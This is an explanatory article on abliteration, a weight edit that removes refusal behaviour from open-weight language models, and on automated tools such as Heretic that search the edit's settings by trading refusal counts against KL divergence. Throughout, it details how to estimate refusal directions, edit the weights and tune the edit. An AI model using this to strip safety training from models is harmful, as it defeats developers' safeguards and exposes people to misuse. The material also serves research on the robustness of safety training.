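# Automated search for abliteration settings: trading refusals against KL divergence

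## What is abliteration, and what had to be chosen by hand?

Abliteration is an edit to a trained language model that stops it refusing requests. It changes some of the model's weights by a formula, without further training. The finding behind it dates from 2024, and at first people had to choose the edit's settings and judge each result themselves. Since late 2025, programs such as the open-source tool Heretic have automated that work. They build many versions of the edit and keep those that leave few refusals while changing the model's other behaviour little. They measure that change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

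### Open weights and refusal training

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, so customers can only send text and read the replies. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Examples are the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families, whose older and newer releases *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot recall it.

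A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. After its initial training on a very large body of text, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of declining. Developers add the habit in later stages, which *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes. They begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. During this stage, a penalty based on KL divergence, the measure now also used to guide the removal of refusals, keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation,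 a newer method, uses the same kind of comparison without the second model.

Refusal training doesn't create a separate component that a developer could lock. It changes the same weights the model uses for grammar and arithmetic, and the change may be shallow. Young cites research in which safety training sometimes changed little beyond the first few tokens of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). A company that runs its own service can also use a second model to screen what goes in and out, but someone running a downloaded model decides whether to use such a screen. People could already undo refusal training by retraining a model on harmful examples, and abliteration made the retraining unnecessary.

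### The residual stream

For each token of its input, a model keeps a running list of numbers, usually several thousand of them. The list passes through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 64 in OLMo-2-32B. This running list, or vector, is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, in two steps:

x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Here x is the vector as it enters the layer and x′ is the vector as it leaves. Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP is a small network that then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

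Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so whatever one layer writes stays there for all later layers unless one of them writes its opposite.

Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, four thousand numbers mark a point in a space with four thousand dimensions. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in that space, so that how far the point lies along a direction gives the amount of that concept in the model's current state. This idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, has held up well enough to be useful, though nobody has shown that every concept works this way.

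### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, went looking for refusal in this space. They ran a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at a given layer and token, and averaged the recordings within each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

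r = (average over harmful prompts) − (average over harmless prompts)

They then rescaled r to length 1, because only its direction matters. If the harmful prompts averaged (4, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), the difference would be (3, 0) and the refusal direction (1, 0). The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two sets share (for instance, both are requests in English to a chatbot) and leave what sets them apart. Researchers still estimate the direction in much this way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes a direction for every layer, but from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered.

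Two sets of prompts can differ on average along a direction that has no influence on the answer, so Arditi and colleagues tested the effect by intervening. They found a single direction in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the residual stream largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

The "refusal direction" is named for this effect. Arditi and colleagues made no claim about what the direction represents, and it could be something closer to danger than to refusing. *Minionese*, a 2026 benchmark study of safety across languages, summarizes later work by Zhao and colleagues that separates the two. They extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and found that a model may still register a request as harmful when a trick prompt suppresses the refusal.

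Later work also disputes whether one direction is enough. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found families of directions that each control refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

### The edit to the weights

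Erasing a direction while the model runs means intervening at every token. A change to the weights has the same effect for good. The parts of a layer that add to the residual stream do so through a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Young's 2025 comparison gives the edit to such a matrix as

W′ = W − α r rᵀ W

W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. The refusal direction r is a column vector scaled to length 1, and rᵀ is the same vector written as a row. The ablation strength α sets how much of the refusal direction the edit removes at that layer, from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes all of it. The product rᵀW picks out how much of the matrix's output lies along the refusal direction. Multiplying that amount by r turns it back into a vector along r, which the edit scales by α and subtracts.

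Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a matrix outputs (3, 4) for some prompt. The part of the output along the refusal direction is 3×1 + 4×0 = 3, or (3, 0) as a vector. At strength 1, the edited matrix outputs (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4). At strength 0.5, it subtracts half as much and outputs (1.5, 4). Neither edit changes the second number. Because the edit changes the matrix itself, it applies to every prompt. For example, an output that would have been (−2, 7) becomes (0, 7) at strength 1.

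Arditi and colleagues applied the edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so no layer can write anything along r for later layers to respond to. However, Gemma and OLMo models rescale a layer's output between the matrix and the stream, and Young noted in the 2026 study that in these models part of the removed direction still gets through.

### Why the edit reaches other abilities

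In the example, the second number didn't change because r pointed exactly along the first. An estimated direction is rarely that accurate. Suppose the first number stands for refusal, the second stands for arithmetic, and the estimated r is (0.8, 0.6), which also has length 1. The output (3, 4) then has 3×0.8 + 4×0.6 = 4.8 along r, and at strength 1 the edit leaves (−0.84, 1.12). The refusal number has gone past zero, and the arithmetic number has fallen from 4 to 1.12. A strength of about 0.78 would bring the refusal number to 0, but arithmetic would still fall to 1.75, because any positive strength along this r changes both numbers.

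Real refusal directions seem to be tilted like this. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) compares the refusal direction with directions for coding, logic, mathematics and writing style. The refusal direction overlapped with several of them, and removing it in the ordinary way suppressed the coding, logic and mathematics directions nearly as strongly as those tied to refusal. These overlaps are between directions inside a model, so they don't directly measure how many arithmetic problems it will get wrong after the removal.

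Part of the trouble is that harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject, tone and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness, and subtracting their averages keeps all of these differences. Young mentions that Petrov got no working refusal direction from this method when the harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones. This suggests that the usual estimate depends partly on subject matter, although a single result could also reflect the particular models and prompts.

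*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) pointed out a problem that remains even when the direction is perfectly aimed. Removing a direction at full strength sets the model's state along it to zero, which need not mean "no refusal". If harmless prompts typically give 1 along the refusal direction and harmful ones give 3, the edit moves both to 0, a value that neither kind of prompt normally produces. An output of (1, 4) for a request about gardening becomes (0, 4), though it contained no refusal to remove. In a recurrent language model from the RWKV family, which is not a transformer, the edit reduced the output to strings of stray characters. When the researchers shifted the zero point to the average for harmless prompts, the same model wrote coherent text. The plain edit does much less damage to most transformers. Arditi and colleagues saw little change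 on most standard tests except TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Wollschläger and colleagues also measured a lower TruthfulQA score in all seven models they tried.

### What a person had to choose

The formula leaves three things open: which r, which layers' matrices to edit, and what α.

There are many candidate directions to choose from, because each combination of layer and token position at which one might record the stream gives its own difference of averages. A model with 28 layers and five plausible positions gives 140 candidates. Wollschläger and colleagues found that for many models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, most candidates had side effects too large for the edit to count as a success. Marshall and colleagues chose a layer by reading what the model wrote after the edit, and reported that a poor choice either did nothing or produced nonsense.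 Arditi and colleagues more systematically tested each candidate on a separate set of prompts. They scored it on whether removing it stopped refusals, whether adding it caused them, and how far removing it moved the model's probabilities on harmless prompts. The last score was a KL divergence, which today's search programs also use, though in 2024 they applied it only to choosing the direction.

The type of refusal also matters. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, some harmful, some impossible for a chatbot to fulfil, and some too vague to answer. In one Gemma model, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of them made the model refuse more, in much the same pattern. Removing the safety direction had less uniform effects, and the models still declined roughly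 30 to 50 per cent of vague or impossible requests.

If you edit only a few layers, the others can still write the refusal direction back into the residual stream. Young cites research on self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate for a removed component. Editing every layer leaves none to write the direction back, but it also disturbs every layer, including those where the estimated direction overlaps most with something useful.

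Strength has the same problem in a simpler form. In the two-number example, half strength left half of the refusal signal in place, which may still be enough to make the model refuse. More strength also removes more of whatever else r represents, and on harmless prompts it pushes the model's state further from its normal value.

The direction, layers and strength can't be chosen one at a time, because the best choice of each depends on the others. A cleaner direction allows a stronger edit. A light edit across many layers can remove as much refusal as a heavy edit to a few, while doing different damage elsewhere. Settings that reduce refusals further also tend to move the model further from the original, so someone has to decide how much change to accept for fewer refusals. The best settings for one model are a poor guide to the next, because the layer and token position that work best differ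 between models.

There are also far too many combinations to try by hand. The 140 candidate directions above, the 406 possible unbroken runs of layers in a 28-layer model, and only ten possible strengths give 568,400 versions of the edit, even if the strength is the same at every layer. People instead built a version, read some of its answers, changed a setting and built another, or they accepted a tool's defaults. Young wrote in 2026 that results depended on a hand-chosen layer and strength, and that tools differed greatly in how much ability the edited models kept.

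People read the answers to judge whether the model still refused and whether it was otherwise unchanged. A program that can score both can also build and compare versions of the model, using earlier scores to choose which to try next. Heretic does this for direction, layers and strength together.

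## How does the automated search work?

Heretic tunes abliteration much as engineers tune neural network training. Engineers can't calculate the best training settings in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step, so they use a program to search for them. Heretic chooses its abliteration settings with Optuna, an open-source library for this kind of search.

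The program begins by computing refusal directions from the original model. It then repeats a loop:

1. Propose settings for the edit.
2. Apply the edit to the model.
3. Score the edited model on harmful prompts and on harmless ones.
4. Record the settings and the two scores as one trial.
5. Undo the edit and return to step 1, or stop if the agreed number of trials has run out.

### One pass through the loop

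p-e-w's *Heretic* computes one refusal direction per layer, using the usual difference of averages. Arditi and colleagues compared several token positions, but Heretic uses only the model's state just before it writes the first token of its answer, so a 28-layer model gives 28 directions instead of 140. The program computes them once and reuses them in every trial.

Applying and undoing an edit takes little compute because the change to each matrix can be stored as one column and one row of numbers. The edit subtracts α r rᵀW from the matrix W, where αr is the column and rᵀW is the row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the column and row together hold 8,192 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the matrix. Heretic can keep the change in a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original matrix alone during the search. Young, who ran the tool on ten models for the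 2026 study, notes that it resets the adapter to zero before every trial, so damage from a bad trial doesn't carry over to the next one.

For the refusal count, the edited model answers a fixed set of harmful prompts, and the program counts the answers that contain a listed phrase such as "I cannot". For the KL divergence, the program looks at only the first token of the answer to each harmless prompt. It compares the probabilities that the edited and original models give to each possible first token, then averages the result over the harmless prompts. A value of 0 means the edit did not change these probabilities. Both scores only roughly measure what people care about, but a program can compute them the same way every time.

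Young used separate prompts for finding the directions and for scoring the trials. Every trial uses the same scoring prompts, so a long search can still find settings that happen to suit those prompts. Young therefore tested the chosen models again on held-out prompts.

### What the search varies

A trial can remove one direction throughout the model, or it can give each layer its own. In a model with one shared direction, the number that selects the direction doesn't have to be whole. For instance, 12.25 means three parts of layer 12's direction to one part of layer 13's. If layer 12's direction is (1, 0) and layer 13's is (0.6, 0.8), the blend is

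0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 0.2)

Rescaling this to length 1 gives about (0.98, 0.22).

p-e-w writes that blending often lets the search find a better direction than any single layer provides, but offers no comparison with blending switched off. The blends are also a fairly small family. Each lies between the directions of two neighbouring layers, so the search can't reach a direction unlike all of them. Wollschläger and colleagues could, because they adjusted the numbers in the direction itself by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks.

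Heretic uses four numbers to set the ablation strength at every layer. The strength peaks at one layer, falls in a straight line on both sides to a lower value, and is zero at layers farther away. The four numbers are the height of the peak, its position, the lower value, and how many layers from the peak the strength reaches that value. Choosing the strength separately for each of 28 layers would give 10²⁸ combinations, even with only ten possible strengths.

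In an invented example, the strength peaks at 0.8 at layer 10 and falls to 0.2 three layers away. Layers 7 to 13 then have strengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the edit leaves all other layers unchanged. This shape makes the search manageable, but if the best edit for some model were strong in early and late layers and weak in between, the search could only approximate it.

In each layer, the program edits one attention matrix and one MLP matrix. The two kinds of matrix have separate strength profiles because, according to p-e-w, MLP edits tend to damage the model more than attention edits do, so a single profile would be too strong for the MLP or too weak for attention. Each profile has four settings, and the direction adds one more, for a total of nine.

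The search tunes nine settings, but people choose the kind of edit beforehand. They decide whether to remove the plain refusal direction or a modified one, such as the refusal direction without the part it shares with the average state on harmless prompts. They also choose the prompts, the list of refusal phrases and the number of trials. A poor choice of any of these can lead to a bad result, however well the search tunes the settings.

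### How TPE picks the next trial

The program can test only a few of the possible versions. Optuna chooses them with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011. TPE uses the results of earlier trials to identify settings that look promising.

The method is easiest to follow with a single score, where lower is better. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes it roughly as follows. TPE starts by running some trials with random settings, because it has no earlier results to use. It then sorts the trials by score and splits them into a small better group and a larger worse group.

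For each group, TPE builds a curve, called a Parzen estimator, that is high where the group's settings are common. The curve is the average of a small bump at each trial's setting and one very broad bump that covers the whole range. "Tree-structured" means the method can handle settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value. For example, the number that selects a shared direction has no meaning when every layer uses its own direction.

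TPE next draws some candidate settings from the better group's curve. For each candidate it computes

ratio = height of the better curve ÷ height of the worse curve

and it runs the candidate with the highest ratio. When the new score arrives, TPE sorts and splits all the trials again, so an early success can drop into the worse group once better trials appear.

Suppose ablation strength is the only setting and ten trials have finished. The two best had strengths 0.5 and 0.6. The other eight had 0.1, 0.12, 0.4, 0.52, 0.7, 0.78, 0.8 and 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each bump be a rectangular block that reaches 0.1 to either side and has height 5, and let the broad bump have height 1 everywhere. (TPE really uses bell-shaped bumps.) At strength 0.55 the blocks of both good trials overlap, so the better curve has height (5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3.67. Only one of the eight worse trials, the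 one at 0.52, reaches that far, so the worse curve has height (5 + 1) ÷ 9 = 0.67. The same sums give the heights at two other strengths:

| Strength | Better curve | Worse curve | Ratio | Implied chance of a good trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 43% |
| 0.85 | 0.33 | 1.78 | 0.19 | 4% |

The last column comes from Bayes' theorem. If γ is the share of trials in the better group, here 0.2, then

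chance = γ × better ÷ (γ × better + (1 − γ) × worse)

This chance rises with the ratio, so TPE only needs to compare ratios. No trial came near 0.25, so the 43 per cent there comes from the broad bump alone and mostly reflects a lack of data. It is still higher than the figure for 0.85, where three trials have already done badly, so TPE favours the untried setting.

In practice TPE would rarely try 0.25, because it draws its candidates from the better curve, and two thirds of that curve's weight is around 0.5 and 0.6. Watanabe describes TPE as inclined to search locally. The ratio measures how likely a setting is to land in the better group, not how good the result might be, so TPE can favor a likely small improvement over an unlikely large one.

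A local search can take a long time to find the best region. On one standard test function, Watanabe compared two rules for splitting the trials into groups. Neither search was close to the lowest point after 50 trials. One found the right area after about 100 trials and the other after about 500. Watanabe knows of only one proof that TPE eventually finds the best settings. It requires noiseless scores and an occasional random pick, and Watanabe considers random picks unrealistic when trials are few. A failed search for abliteration settings therefore doesn't show that the model can resist the edit, though a good trial does show that an edit at least that good exists.

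### Settings that depend on one another

The original version of TPE builds separate curves for each setting. This is a problem for abliteration, where a strong edit on a few layers and a weak edit on many layers can both do well. Both strengths and both layer counts then look good on their own curves, so TPE could propose a strong edit on many layers, which might badly damage the model.

A multivariate version puts each bump at a complete combination of settings, so "strong" stays paired with "few layers" and "weak" with "many layers". Young used this version in the 2026 study. The random start still matters, because the search can't learn much until some trials land in the right part of a much larger space.

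In that study, Young gave every main search the same random seed, so searches over the same settings began with identical random trials. In two cases, two models ended up with the same chosen settings. Most likely, the winning trials came from the shared random start, and no later trial proposed by TPE did better under the selection rule.

In Watanabe's tests, an optimiser called HEBO usually beat TPE, except on problems with 30 settings. For a problem of that size, HEBO took 2.5 hours just to propose 200 sets of settings, and TPE was much faster. With only nine settings, HEBO might be worth the extra time, but none of these tests involved abliteration.

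### Two scores at once

With two scores, the program can't simply sort the trials from best to worse. Take six invented trials:

| Trial | Refusals out of 100 | First-token KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.02 |
| B | 15 | 0.06 |
| C | 18 | 0.09 |
| D | 6 | 0.12 |
| E | 6 | 0.30 |
| F | 3 | 0.45 |

One option is to add the two scores together. If each 0.01 of KL divergence counts as much as one refusal, D has the lowest total, 6 + 12 = 18, against 21 for B. If each 0.01 counts as two refusals, B has the lowest, 15 + 12 = 27, against 30 for D. So someone has to choose the weighting before the search starts, without knowing what trade-offs the model allows.

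*Multiobjective Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Ozaki, Tanigaki and colleagues, 2022) extends TPE so that it doesn't need an exchange rate. It uses a standard definition in which one trial dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. B dominates C because it has fewer refusals and a lower KL divergence. D dominates E because both have 6 refusals and D has the lower KL divergence.

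No trial dominates A, B, D or F, so these four form the Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another always improves one measure and worsens the other. A has the most refusals of all six trials but is still on the front because it changed the model the least.

The extended method also splits trials into better and worse groups, but it does so by rank. Trials on the front have rank 1. C and E have rank 2, since only rank-1 trials dominate them. The program fills the better group with rank-1 trials, then rank 2, and so on until the group is full. If only part of a rank fits, the program has to choose among that rank's trials, which don't dominate each other.

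It makes this choice by area. Draw refusals on one axis and KL divergence on the other, and fix a corner with poor values on both, say 50 refusals and a KL divergence of 0.5. Each trial then covers the rectangle between itself and the corner, which contains every result that it equals or beats. Take a better group with room for two trials. The rectangles have these areas:

- A: (50 − 40) × (0.5 − 0.02) = 4.8
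- B: (50 − 15) × (0.5 − 0.06) = 15.4
- D: (50 − 6) × (0.5 − 0.12) = 16.72
- F: (50 − 3) × (0.5 − 0.45) = 2.35

The program picks D first because it covers the most area, then adds the trial that covers the most new area. B would add 2.1, A 1.0 and F 0.15, so B joins D. TPE can now build its two curves as before. Ozaki and colleagues also give trials that add more area more weight in the curve for the better trials, so D would count for more than B.

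The position of the corner affects which trials the search favours. If the group had room for a third trial, A would be added, because it adds 0.4 and F adds only 0.15. If the corner were at a KL divergence of 1 instead of 0.5, F would be added, because it would add 1.65 and A still 0.4. The search will therefore favour some parts of the front even though nobody has set a weighting between refusals and KL divergence. In parts it seldom explored, points on the front may be worse than the best the model could achieve.

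### Choosing one trial

The search produces a Pareto front of trials, so a person who wants a single model has to pick one. A common way is to set a cap on KL divergence and take the trial with the fewest refusals within that cap.

The cap on KL divergence determines which of the six trials becomes the published model. With a cap of 0.1, A, B and C qualify, and B is selected, with 15 refusals on 100 prompts and a KL divergence of 0.06. With a cap of 0.2, D also qualifies and is selected, with 6 refusals and a KL divergence of 0.12. A cap of 0.5 would select F, and no trial qualifies under a cap of 0.01.

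More trials might find something better than B or D, but the search would still end with several trials, some with fewer refusals and some with less change. How much change to accept depends on what the model is for. Someone who needs reliable arithmetic might want a tight cap on change, while someone who cares only about refusals might not want a cap at all. The search can show how many refusals would remain under each cap, but a person has to choose the cap.

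In the 2025 comparison, Young called KL divergences below 0.1 excellent preservation and those above 1 a significant shift. These labels are useful, but the cutoffs don't follow from the definition of KL divergence, and nothing special happens to a model at 0.1. In the 2026 study, Young used a cap of 0.1 for every model, broke ties in favour of the lower KL divergence, and chose no trial if none met the cap. Young then repeated the selection with caps of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 to see how much the results depended on the cap.

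The 2026 study also recorded whether the cap was binding, meaning that some trial above it had fewer refusals than the selected one. In the example, a cap of 0.1 binds because D, E and F all have fewer refusals than B. If a cap doesn't bind, relaxing it would not reduce refusals unless the search also found new trials. Comparing two models under the same cap can therefore test the cap for one model and the search for the other.

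After the selection, the program adds the chosen change to the original weights and saves the result as an ordinary model that runs without Heretic. Only the edited matrices differ from the original.

### A search without a refusal direction

By November 2026, Heretic 2.0 used a different kind of edit by default, called arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA). According to Young, who relies on the developer's own account, ARA works out a separate change for each matrix from what that matrix does on harmful and harmless prompts, without estimating a refusal direction.

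Removing a single direction can miss part of the difference between harmful and harmless outputs. As a simplified example, suppose a matrix outputs (0, 0) on harmless prompts, (3, 0) on one kind of harmful prompt and (0, 3) on another. The average harmful output is (1.5, 1.5), so the refusal direction is about (0.71, 0.71). Removing it at full strength turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5) and (0, 3) into (−1.5, 1.5). Both outputs move closer to the harmless output but don't reach it, because the average direction matches neither kind of harmful prompt. Some direction-based methods address this by removing several directions.

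ARA records each matrix's inputs and outputs for harmless and harmful prompts. It then looks for a change to the matrix that keeps the outputs for harmless prompts where they are and moves the outputs for harmful prompts close to them. The objective also rewards moving the outputs for harmful prompts away from their original positions. The program optimizes one matrix at a time with a standard numerical method, so it never trains the model as a whole. This is still closer to training than subtracting a direction is, because it fits the changes to examples.

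The rank of a change is the number of independent directions along which it can alter the output. Removing one direction has rank 1. ARA allows a higher rank, up to a limit set beforehand. If refusal shows up in a matrix's outputs in several ways, ARA can respond to as many of them as the limit allows, without assuming that refusal is a direction, a group of directions or any other particular shape.

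TPE still proposes settings, and the program still builds a version, scores it on the same two measures and records a trial. But the search now varies which layers to edit and how much weight to give each part of the objective, rather than varying a direction and its strength profiles. Each trial takes longer because the program has to solve for a new change to every edited matrix.

A refusal direction is a single average over all the prompts, so a few odd ones have little influence. ARA instead compares each harmful output with the harmless outputs nearest to it, which leaves more room to fit peculiarities of the sample. Young raises this as a possible weakness and notes that the developer had not yet published an analysis of the method.

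## What do the refusal count and KL divergence measure, and what do they miss?

Heretic's search scores every kind of edit only by its refusal count and first-token KL divergence. A trial whose edit ruins the model's long division without changing either score can still rank best.

### KL divergence, step by step

Call the original model's probabilities for the first token of an answer P and the edited model's Q. The formula that Young gave in 2025 is

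D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) ÷ Q(i))

The sum runs over every token i that the model could write, and ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is the nat.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The three terms are

- 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6) = 0.1079
- 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.25) = −0.0446
- 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.15) = −0.0405

and they add up to about 0.023 nats. A single term can be negative, but the total never is. The order matters a little. Swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.024.

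If the original model is certain of its first token, the KL divergence is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the edited model gives to that token. A value of 0.1 then means q is about 90 per cent, and a value of 1 means it is about 37 per cent. Real models are seldom certain, so this is only a rough guide.

The search averages KL divergence over 100 harmless prompts, so a low value doesn't rule out large changes on a few of them. An average of 0.1 could mean that every prompt has a divergence of 0.1, or that 95 prompts have none and five have a divergence of 2, which would be a severe change to a few kinds of question. Young adds that values may not be comparable between models with different vocabularies, so a cap of 0.1 may allow more change in one model than in another.

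### Why only the first token?

The program probably measures KL divergence on the first token to save compute. One pass through the model gives the probabilities of every possible first token, without generating any text. In the 2026 study, Young groups this measure with the phrase count as "cheap signals".

Later tokens are also harder to compare. The first token follows the same prompt in both models, so any difference in its probabilities comes from the edit. If the original model starts with "Here" and the edited one with "Sure", their second tokens follow different text, so a difference in those probabilities could come from the edit or from the text.

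First-token KL divergence is a poor guide to how much an edit damages the rest of an answer, and it can overstate or understate the damage. Suppose the original model opens with "Here" 90 per cent of the time and "The" 10 per cent of the time, and the edit reverses these figures. The KL divergence is 1.76, which suggests serious damage, but the answers may be just as good. Suppose instead that an edit leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged but adds a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step of a 50-step calculation. The KL divergence is 0, but about 39 per cent of the calculations contain a new mistake.

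Two of the Qwen models in the 2026 study normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The search skipped that stage, so neither score covered it.

### Low KL divergence, worse arithmetic

Young's 2025 comparison includes a real case of this mismatch. Young edited eight models with Heretic and tested some of them on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. The margins below are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

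| Model | First-token KL divergence | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 44.58% ± 2.68 | 40.11% ± 2.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 48.52% ± 2.70 | 48.37% ± 2.70 |

DeepSeek-7B had the lowest KL divergence of the eight and lost about 4.5 points. Mistral-7B had seven times as much and barely moved.

DeepSeek probably got worse at mathematics, but by an uncertain amount. If its two scores are treated as independent, the interval for the drop runs from about 0.7 to 8.2 points. The intervals for the scores themselves overlap slightly, between 41.9 and 42.8 per cent, but that overlap doesn't settle whether the drop is real. DeepSeek's scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense fell by less than half a point. A third model, Yi-1.5-9B, is a clearer example. Its KL divergence of 0.248 was lower than Mistral's, but it lost 18.8 points on GSM8K.

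The three models show that a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee intact arithmetic, but with so few models and only one search per model, Young couldn't show how often arithmetic gets worse despite a low KL divergence. In the 2026 study, Young averaged each model's change on five benchmarks (knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and two tests of coding) for 56 edited models, and compared the average with the first-token KL divergence. The rank correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.03, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24, so KL divergence was essentially no help in predicting which models had kept more of their ability.

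### Measuring the whole answer

Young also measured divergence over whole answers, in a way that avoids the problem of the two models writing different text. The original model first answers 350 harmless prompts. The edited model then reads those same answers token by token, and the program records the probability it gives to each token that the original wrote. The divergence is the average, over all the tokens, of

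ln(original model's probability ÷ edited model's probability)

For example, the original model might write a three-token answer, giving the tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, while the edited model gives the same tokens 0.6, 0.9 and 0.55. The three terms are 0.288, 0 and −0.095, and their average is 0.064 nats per token. This isn't quite the KL divergence from the formula above, because it uses only the tokens the original model wrote and ignores how the rest of the probability is spread.

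Models that diverged more over whole answers did tend to lose more on benchmarks. The correlation between this divergence and the change in benchmark scores was −0.48, with an interval from −0.66 to −0.24.

Edits that meet the same limit on first-token KL divergence can differ widely in whole-answer divergence and lost coding ability. Young selected several edits of Gemma-4-31B under a cap of 0.1 on first-token divergence. One direction-based edit had a whole-answer divergence of 0.007, and the ARA edit had 0.279, about 40 times as much. On HumanEval, a coding test, the direction-based edit lost 1.8 points and the ARA edit lost 6.7. An experimental variant of the direction-based edit, selected under the same cap, lost 53 points from a starting score of 92.7.

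The two correlations still don't make a clean contest between first tokens and whole answers, for three reasons:

- Young had selected all 56 models under the cap of 0.1, so their first-token values lay in a narrow band. A measure that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The result doesn't show that a value of 1.6 would be harmless.
- The two measures used different prompts. The first-token figure came from the ordinary requests used in the search, and the whole-answer figure came from held-out prompts that test for needless refusals.
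- The original models refused some of those harmless held-out prompts. An edit that removes refusals makes such answers less likely, which raises the whole-answer divergence even though nothing useful has been lost. Needless refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models from the study's main searches.

I would still trust the whole-answer figure more as a warning of damage, mainly because the study's largest losses occurred under the first-token cap. Most other changes were small. Across the 42 models, the average benchmark change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and Young regards differences of one or two points as noise.

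Benchmarks can also miss changes in a model's behavior. Young cites work by Fafuła in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had never triggered refusals, a change that arithmetic or coding tests wouldn't detect.

### Counting refusals by phrase

The 2026 study counted refusals by giving the model 100 harmful prompts, limiting each answer to 100 tokens and searching the answers for 33 phrases. The program ignores capitals and formatting, and it counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of the phrases. This method is fast, needs no second model and always gives the same result for the same text.

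Young described two ways the refusal count can go wrong. An answer that warns that something is illegal but then explains it counts as a refusal if the warning contains a listed phrase. An answer that declines in words that aren't on the list counts as compliance. The 100-token limit adds another error, since a model that starts to answer and declines three paragraphs later also counts as complying.

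A broken model can get a refusal count of 0, because strings of stray characters contain no refusal phrases. This is one reason the search also needs KL divergence. In one search on Gemma-4-31B, every trial with a KL divergence below 3 left at least 98 refusals out of 100, and only trials above 8 reached zero. On the rough scale above, a value of 8 means that a first token the original model was certain of now has about a 1 in 3,000 chance. Young doesn't report what the models in those trials wrote, but a count of 0 at that KL divergence isn't evidence that a model is useful.

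Even if the phrase list made no mistakes, 100 prompts would be a small sample. If 3 of 100 answers are refusals, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the underlying rate is about 1.0 to 8.5 per cent. In the 2025 comparison, DeepSeek-7B had 16 refusals and Llama-3.1-8B had 24. Their intervals were about 10 to 24 per cent and 17 to 33 per cent, so these results don't show with confidence which model refuses less. A larger sample narrows the interval. With 972 held-out prompts, a rate of 3.9 per cent has an interval of 2.9 to 5.3 per cent.

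These intervals describe what might happen with other prompts of the same kind, but not with different kinds of prompts or other ways of running the model. The search always takes the most probable next token, whereas chatbots often pick at random among the likely ones. Young cites research in which the method of picking tokens changed how often models complied.

### Phrases against judge models

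Another way to count refusals is to give each answer to a judge model, a separate model that labels it as a refusal or not. Young tried this in 2025 on 900 answers from six abliterated models. Phrase matching counted 72.2 per cent of the answers as non-refusals, while a classifier trained on chatbot answers counted 95.7 per cent. Most of the disagreements between the two methods were over answers that carry a disclaimer but still try to help. The classifier had a separate label for these, and Young counted them as non-refusals.

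The gap was 6.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 50 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Phrase matching gave Qwen2.5-7B the highest refusal rate of the six models, but the classifier found no refusals from it.

Young then removed general safety words such as "illegal" from the phrase list. With the shorter list, 96.8 per cent of the answers counted as non-refusals, close to the classifier's 95.7 per cent, but the two methods mostly flagged different answers as refusals. The percentages imply that the classifier flagged about 39 of the 900 answers and the shorter list about 29, with only 11 flagged by both.

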